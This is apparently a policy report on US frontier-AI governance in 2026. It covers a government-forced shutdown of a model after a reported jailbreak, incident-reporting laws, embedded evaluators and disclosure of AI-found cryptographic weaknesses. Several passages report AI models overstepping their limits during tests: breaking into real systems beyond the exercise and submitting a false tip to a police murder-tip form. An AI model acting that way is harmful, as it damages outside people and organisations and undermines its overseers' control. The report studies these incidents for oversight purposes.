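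Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a vulnerability. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Companies also had a legal reason not to share information. A 2015 law shields companies that share cyber threat information with the government, but at launch it was due to expire on 30 September, and K&L Gates doubted that reports sent through a university would automatically qualify for protection. A lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that a bank reporting its own flaws could attract regulators' attention or lawsuits.

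Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. This would be useful because AI tools find flaws faster than people can repair them. The choice of the Treasury as host had puzzled some in the industry from the start, since CISA normally does this work. In November, a cyber incident hit systems at the Treasury's financial crimes unit, according to *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (Federal News Network, 2026).

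The White House says it finished the voluntary framework by 1 August but does not plan to publish it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check the framework or the classified tests, so they have only the government's word that it met this deadline.

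Some of the framework's contents leaked. It covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, and it defines neither condition clearly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access to it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the 4 August meeting agreed to the arrangement, and that officials want models as close to ready for launch as possible. This means testers will examine nearly the same product that customers get, but the government may learn of a new capability weeks after the company has found it.

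The framework leaves out open-weight models. A government cannot do much about such a model after its release, so a review beforehand would be especially valuable. But many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and unlikely to volunteer for one. American open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

Early reviews took place before the framework was in place. The government worked with OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that month, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

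### Policy by phone call, or a fast response?

Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote their article five days after the cancelled signing. They considered the draft about as mild as a serious response could be. It was voluntary, focused on the government's own defences and expressly ruled out licensing. If a few calls could stop even that, they argued, the administration had no reliable way to settle disagreements about frontier AI. They expected companies to keep giving officials access through back channels, on terms that varied by case. When a real attack came, they argued, the White House would improvise under pressure and probably overreach.

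Trump signed a week later, so the calls did less harm than the article suggested they might. The order came eight weeks after the announcement, which is fast for a government. President Biden signed an order on AI 334 days after ChatGPT's release. Voluntary terms helped because the executive branch has no clear legal authority to demand that companies submit models for approval, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*. A binding scheme would probably have needed Congress. Voluntary terms are also easier to revise when the technology changes, and the main developers were willing to cooperate.

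But the government moved this fast largely because Anthropic warned officials early and gave them those eight weeks by keeping the model off the market while they argued. The framework was ready on day 116, just short of four months, UK AISI's low estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up in hacking. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale in April, attackers would have begun looking for ways around the model's safeguards before most of the order's measures were in place.

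Frazier and Rozenshtein's complaint about process also persisted after the order was signed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) that the secret standards and the June export restriction together amount to an improvised licensing system, whatever the order says. A company that has seen a rival lose its product for more than two weeks may not feel free to decline a review.

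CISA's wait for access was more damaging for contingency planning than the phone calls, which delayed the order by twelve days. CISA, which smaller hospitals and utilities rely on for advice, went about two months without a model that large banks and technology companies were already using. Ending that wait required an agreement with one company, not an executive order.

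## What happened when the United States restricted Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched the model off for everyone. No government order had caused a frontier model to be withdrawn worldwide before. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

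### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model that day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the programme that had given companies Mythos Preview for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that could help an attacker. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch.

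Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, and he did so that day, Fortune (2026) reports.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company said it was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both versions down within 90 minutes. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

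Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restriction in two stages. On 26 June, a second letter allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The letter also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing them.

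### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department sends to notify one company that a named export now needs a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell computer chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters are private and take effect at once. They often come before a public rule on the same subject, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

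A US agency usually has to publish a draft and take comments before it creates a new duty. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from that requirement (GovInfo). An is-informed letter also needs less agreement within the government than a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS can send a letter without their formal approval. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that BIS had sent the Anthropic letter without an interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reports.

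Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies essential to national security. In the text published by FindLaw, the department may control such a technology by "informing a person that a license is required for export". But this power covers technologies identified through an interagency process, which must include public comment. It is unclear whether Fable 5 went through that process.

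The other ground is a regulation on foreign military intelligence. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will serve the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Venezuela or certain other countries. BIS refuses these licences by default, so an application from Anthropic was unlikely to succeed.

### Why a limit on foreigners became a global shutdown

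Lutnick's letter required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under these rules, a foreign person includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Giving such a person controlled technology inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to their home country. The licence requirement therefore applied to a Canadian engineer working in Seattle as well as to a company in Beijing.

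The order took effect immediately and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the only sure way to comply that evening was to shut out everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

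Using a model over the internet is probably not an export, because the user receives only answers while the model's weights stay on the company's computers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the Commerce Department lacked this power.

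Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the possibility of distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, would not turn every conversation with a model into an export. The department would likely reply that access might amount to handing over the technology. The article bases its argument on the export rules, which do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from the program to its source code.

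Rozenshtein still considered the legal basis plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That argument supports a ban on particular answers better than a ban on all use. The military-intelligence rule also applies to a short list of countries, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off Canada and Britain.

### What review a company can seek

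BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* gives a company 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS. The under secretary must answer within "a reasonable time", and the decision is final. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary agrees to suspend it. In this case, Kessler would have been reviewing a letter signed by Lutnick, Kessler's boss.

Going to court is also difficult. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger needs another argument, such as that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it. If the decision rests on classified information, the government may show that information to the judge but not to the company.

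Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The company had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its product around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, after daily talks with Anthropic.

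### Two accounts of the evidence

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the administration's account on social media the next day. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and he described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the control when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

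Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government. In later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's report also included code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

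Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale. The strongest support for its account is that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic is the public source for that judgment, which concerns the safeguards as a whole.

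The two accounts are partly compatible. If Anthropic thought the finding was trivial, it had reason to refuse to withdraw its best product. The government may also have had other worries. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, mentions reports of concern about unauthorised Chinese access, and Semafor reported that officials thought Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company.

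### What Anthropic agreed to

Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw the letter that ended the controls. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to report any malicious activity. Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, according to DW. Lutnick reserved the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

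Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also assign staff to work with government testers and provide computing power for their research.

The technical fix was a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and that some users complained after the relaunch that Fable 5 had become worse.

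These terms bind only Anthropic, but they affected the rest of the industry. Executive Order 14409 had made early government access voluntary. When a congressman asked how officials would get the next company to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. OpenAI had already restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, without having been sent a letter.

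### How bad is a jailbreak?

Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Some jailbreaks get a model to do one thing it would normally refuse, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities. Testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to block every narrower jailbreak. If so, a government that recalled a model after any successful jailbreak would have to recall every model.

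On 30 June Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four factors, and it is developing the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The last column of the table below applies the factors to Amazon's finding, using Anthropic's evidence.

| Factor | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools already available | Low: weaker models did the same |
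| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it helps with | Low: it unlocked one kind of behaviour |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Not public |
| Discoverability | How easily other people could find or obtain the technique | Not public |

The first factor would have been the most useful in June, because officials can check it by giving the same task to other models. Its score also falls with time, since a jailbreak may give attackers nothing new seven months later, when open-weight models have caught up.

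A government cannot yet use the proposal to decide when to act, because Anthropic has published no formula for combining the scores and no score that would justify withdrawing a model. The companies drafting the proposal also sell the models that would be scored, so a government would need its own testers to score them.

### The response, step by step

The US government learned of the problem two days after launch, which is fast, but this depended on luck. Both the US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Amazon's researchers still found something new, and their finding reached the Treasury because Jassy happened to have a call with the White House.

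The public record is weakest on how the government assessed the risks. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. S&P Global's report of the hearing doesn't mention any particular test of Amazon's finding. Officials had about a day between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, which was too short for a full evaluation but may have been enough to repeat one reported jailbreak and try the same task on GPT-5.5.

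The decision came quickly because one cabinet secretary could sign the letter. Anthropic carried it out in less than five hours. This was possible only because Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled; a letter could not have recalled an open-weight model.

The government told the public very little. The Commerce Department did not release its letter, and customers learned of the shutdown from Anthropic and the press. Bloomberg published the letter's text on 16 June.

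Officials also disagreed on what would end the restriction. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. The letter itself applied "until further notice". Anthropic could meet only the first condition, since the second depended on the government.

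### What it cost users and allies

Anthropic's older models stayed available, so most customers could switch to a weaker one. Companies that had built products on Fable 5 had a harder time. Organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost their best tool for two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

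Allies had no part in the decision and waited longer than Americans to regain access. The 26 June letter restored access to Mythos 5 for US institutions only, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it for foreign partners. Britain had helped to test Fable 5, but its citizens lost access to it along with everyone else.

The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) objected that the order treated users in London, Tokyo and Berlin as equally dangerous. In an interview for Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former White House official, found it absurd that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still let the chips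 used to make them reach China.

Some Europeans saw the shutdown as proof that the United States could cut them off at will. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejected that reading, arguing that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern even if the response was disproportionate. Americans also lost access by accident, because of how Anthropic's service worked, but the US government deliberately applied the order to every ally. Other countries therefore have a stronger reason to build their own models, whatever the United States intended.

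### Useful speed or arbitrary power?

The case for the government is that officials could not know on 12 June whether the jailbreak had unlocked the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. If it had, each extra day that Fable 5 stayed on sale would have given attackers more time to use it. The damage from a successful attack can be permanent, whereas Anthropic could turn Fable 5 back on. A Commerce Department spokesman cited the two weeks between the first letter and the partial restoration as evidence that the department had worked quickly. McGuire credited the administration with recognising that powerful models need regulation, but called its approach reactive and chaotic.

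Critics objected mainly that the government had too much discretion. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, described export controls as the "least answerable instrument" available. At the July hearing, members of both parties questioned the use of private letters or one-off enforcement instead of general rules. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

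Some also suspected that the Fable 5 order was retaliation. The Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. In the separate lawsuit over the blacklisting, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described the government's record justifying its actions as "slim". This doesn't prove that the Fable 5 order was retaliation, and the government's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether there was good reason to give Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request.

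Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a trusted way to evaluate such risks and proportionate remedies. The dispute's resolution supports the second point, because a change to one classifier did much to end a worldwide shutdown. A government could have ordered that change directly and kept a full withdrawal in reserve, although no US law clearly authorizes such an order.

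A faster process can still include review. Italy's urgent order against ChatGPT also came from one official, but the data-protection authority's full panel had to ratify it and did so within nine days. A similar rule for is-informed letters would have let Lutnick act on 12 June but required the department to defend the decision before the end of the month.

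## How would a government learn of a leap?

The White House learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak because Amazon's chief executive happened to be on a call about something else. Governments have more regular channels, including testing agreements, reports required by law, outside evaluators, whistleblowers and foreign intelligence. Most of these depend on a developer choosing to share what it knows, or start working only after someone has been harmed.

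### Testing agreements

Pre-deployment testing, in which a government or outside body tests a model before its release, gives officials the most direct view of what the model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release, and three more developers signed up in May 2026. UK AISI's access also depends on developers' consent.

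A government usually learns of a leap late, because the 30-day access window under Executive Order 14409 is meant for nearly finished models. By then, a company's own staff may have used the model for months.

Government testers can still find things that a benchmark score would not show. UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI published its findings on 4 August, eight weeks after the model's launch.

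### Reports that the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*).

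Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

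A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, builds on California's law but sets a shorter deadline. Unlike those laws, the EU's AI Act includes a duty that depends on the size of a training run instead of on harm.

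| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
| What a developer reports | Critical safety incidents | Safety incidents | Reaching the threshold; serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Two weeks for the threshold; "without undue delay" for incidents |
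| Status in December 2026 | In force | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025; EU enforcement powers since August 2026 |

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model before its training ends. But the notice mainly covers how much computing power went into the model. Frontier models routinely pass the threshold, so a notice about a model with unexpected capabilities may look much like any other.

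### What incident reports miss

Suppose a company discovers during testing that its new model can take over a hospital's network. Nobody has been hurt, the weights are safe and the model did what its testers asked. This capability jump is not a critical safety incident under SB 53, so the 15-day deadline does not apply. The fourth kind of incident requires no injury, but it does require the model to deceive its developer, and a model can be very good at hacking without deceiving anyone.

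Even the theft of a model's weights does not meet the definition until someone dies or is injured, although officials would need to hear about it at once.

The California Legislature wrote in the law's findings that timely incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But the law's definition of an incident covers what such capabilities might do to people, not their emergence.

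Deadlines that run from discovery also do little to speed up reporting when discovery is slow. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computer system during a hacking test. The model had been told that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found the case in August, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If this had been a reportable incident, a report filed about seven months after the incident could still have met the 15-day deadline.

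SB 53 allows California's attorney general and emergency office to pass reports to the federal government but does not require them to, so a report to California may not reach Washington. A later section covers proposals to shorten California's deadlines.

### Models that stay inside the company

The largest gap is models that a company uses but has not released. Most warnings depend on a release. Testers usually get a model just before launch, outsiders run benchmarks after launch, and SB 53 requires a public report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to others. A company that keeps a model to itself can avoid triggering any of these warnings. It might keep the model back because it considers it too dangerous to sell, and in that case officials would have the most reason to know about it.

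Companies rely on models that they have not released to the public. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview described the model as "used heavily" inside the company for coding, producing data and other work, at a time when only certain customers had access to it. An unreleased model can also help build its successor, so one hidden jump in capability may make the next one come sooner.

SB 53 partly covers internal use of models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months, though a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. If a company discovered a new skill in a model the day after sending a summary, the state might not hear about it for three months. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of the tasks models can handle would grow by almost 80 per cent in that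 time.

The AI Act covers less, because its recitals, which explain how to read the law, exempt a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The Commission may still learn of such a model from the notice about computing power.

### Evaluators and employees on the inside

Outside evaluators who work within a company can see models before release and ask about what a written summary would leave out. METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared these staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks.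 Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in November, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can lead a company to find problems before the evaluators have read anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests, for cases in which Claude broke into real systems, and it reported three on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed them only while gathering material for METR, and so found the January break-in.

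Unlike bank examiners, embedded evaluators do not work for a government. Officials who rely on the evaluators' published reports may wait months, as the public did for METR's judgment on Anthropic's July models. To hear sooner, a government would need its own arrangement with the evaluators, but companies might then show the evaluators less.

Employees can warn officials even when their company doesn't want them to. SB 53 bars developers from punishing "covered" employees for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing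 evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to see a startling result may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report legal violations, but a jump in capability may not break any law. Someone who has just seen a surprising test score may also be unable to show that it poses a specific danger. Whistleblowers are more useful for revealing that a company has hidden or played down a risk than for reporting a new capability within days.

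### What outsiders can see

Any government can use public benchmarks, even one without a testing institute, but they mostly measure released models. They also cover only the skills that someone has thought to test.

Companies' published research can give earlier clues. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other attacked a simplified version of AES, a very common encryption method. Neither threatened any system in use, but anyone who read the paper knew four months before the December warnings that AI could help find new weaknesses in cryptography.

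Chips and electricity give the earliest but vaguest signal. A developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent efficiency, would need about a month to reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A data centre of that size takes much longer to build and power, so sales records and grid connections can show who will soon be able to train a very large model, but not what the model will do. SB 53 does not require a company to tell the state when it begins a large training run, and the federal reporting duty that would have required this ended with Executive Order 14110.

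Foreign developers have no reason to warn a rival government. Officials can test open-weight models themselves after release, as UK AISI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before release, they depend on spies, intercepted messages and records of chip purchases. These may reveal that a developer is training a large model, but officials would probably need test results or the model itself to judge its capabilities. For many countries, the fastest source is an ally that has already been told, as Britain found in December.

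### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

They had told the US government first. The table shows how the news spread.

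| When | Who learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 December, exact date withheld | The US government | From Anthropic and OpenAI |
| By 3 December, exact date not public | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | From its US partner, through classified channels |
| By 3 December | Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic | From a private briefing |
| 2 December | The public | From the NSA and two other US agencies, which did not name the companies |
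| 3 December | The public | From the NCSC, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid |
| 5 December | The public | From Anthropic and OpenAI, which identified themselves as the discoverers |

The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These methods are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics, which the weaknesses do not affect. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both messages can be true because an adversary can store encrypted data today and read it years later, so sensitive networks have reason to hurry even if nobody can decrypt it yet.

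On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, after sharing it with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. When the NSA issued its warning two days later, the public could not tell whether it referred to the same research. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that it did not, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He said the discovery behind the NSA's warning affected algorithms already in use and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's. When asked who had made it, he referred the question to the NSA.

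Early private notice let the agencies prepare guidance and brief an ally before the public knew. The NSA's notice came with instructions on which encryption methods to remove, and that night eight large technology companies backed the call for faster migration. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that Australian agencies also urged organisations to speed up.

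Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" but would not publish exact dates, so outsiders cannot check this claim or tell whether officials were told after days or months. The companies may have a security reason for withholding the dates, since rivals could use them to gauge how hard the weaknesses were to find.

The incident rules in California and the EU would not have required the report, because the weaknesses had hurt nobody. The disclosure depended on cooperation. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked it to promises the companies had made in what he called the "White House Accord" (quoted in Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

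### The false police tip

The other case involved no new skill. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page that collects tips about unsolved murders, Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026). Until then the police had not known about the tip. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Two days later Anthropic published the case along with several others, some of which involved federal, state and local government websites. It briefed the White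 House and notified each agency.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these cases as "minimal", which seems fair for a form that ended up as spam. The delay is more worrying. In the cryptography case, researchers were testing for a particular skill and knew at once that a positive result mattered. Here a model did something its developer had not intended during a routine task, and the evidence was in one of a huge number of records. The police could not raise the alarm because their system had discarded the tip.

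Part of the problem is the number of records. After finding the January break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found no other case as serious as the four break-ins. But Anthropic started it only after learning what kind of incident to look for, and relied on an AI model to review the behaviour of other AI models.

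A duty to report quickly would have done little for Philadelphia unless Anthropic had found the tip sooner. To learn of behaviour that nobody expects, governments need developers to monitor their models continuously, because a reporting deadline only helps once a developer has found the behaviour.

### Should early notice be mandatory?

One argument for a legal duty to report is that governments now rely heavily on developers' goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses. Another company might keep quiet because it was racing a competitor or was in a dispute with part of the government, as Anthropic was in April. The California Legislature found in 2025 that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A duty to report on discovery would also give defenders the weeks between discovery and release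 to prepare.

Leaks are a serious objection. An attacker who hears that a weakness exists, even without learning the method, knows there is something to find. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote publicly that the company had been briefed, and he advised readers to assume that the problem extended to anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of cryptography (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Every extra recipient makes such hints more likely. Government computers are not perfectly safe either, as the November incident at the US Treasury showed. SB 53 partly addresses the risk of leaks. It lets only staff with a specific need to know see the summaries on internal use, and it exempts those summaries from the state's public-records law.

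Critics also worry about false alarms. In the first days of December, the price of Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared as investors tried to interpret the official warnings. But those investors were reacting to public statements. A mistaken private notice to a small technical office does little harm, provided that testers check it before anyone acts.

Fable 5 was shut down about a day after the Treasury heard of the jailbreak, so companies may doubt that officials would wait before acting. A developer that expects the same treatment has a reason to report as little as the law allows. A notice law could reduce that fear by stating that a report does not by itself give officials the power to delay a release, much as Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing.

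The burden on developers would be fairly small if the duty were narrow. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A law could require them to tell the government, confidentially and within a few days, whenever a model crosses one of those thresholds in an internal test. The duty would cover unreleased models and would apply even if no harm had occurred. Small developers would be exempt, and large ones would be reporting tests they had already run. A broader duty to report every surprising result would be much harder to defend, because it would overwhelm a small office with notices.

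The main weakness of even a narrow duty is that companies would still choose the thresholds and tests. A company that must report what it finds has a reason to look less carefully. Governments would need some way to check, such as running their own tests or placing evaluators inside companies with permission to contact the government directly. The reporting system that President Trump's AI task force is planning (covered in a later section) will face the same problem.

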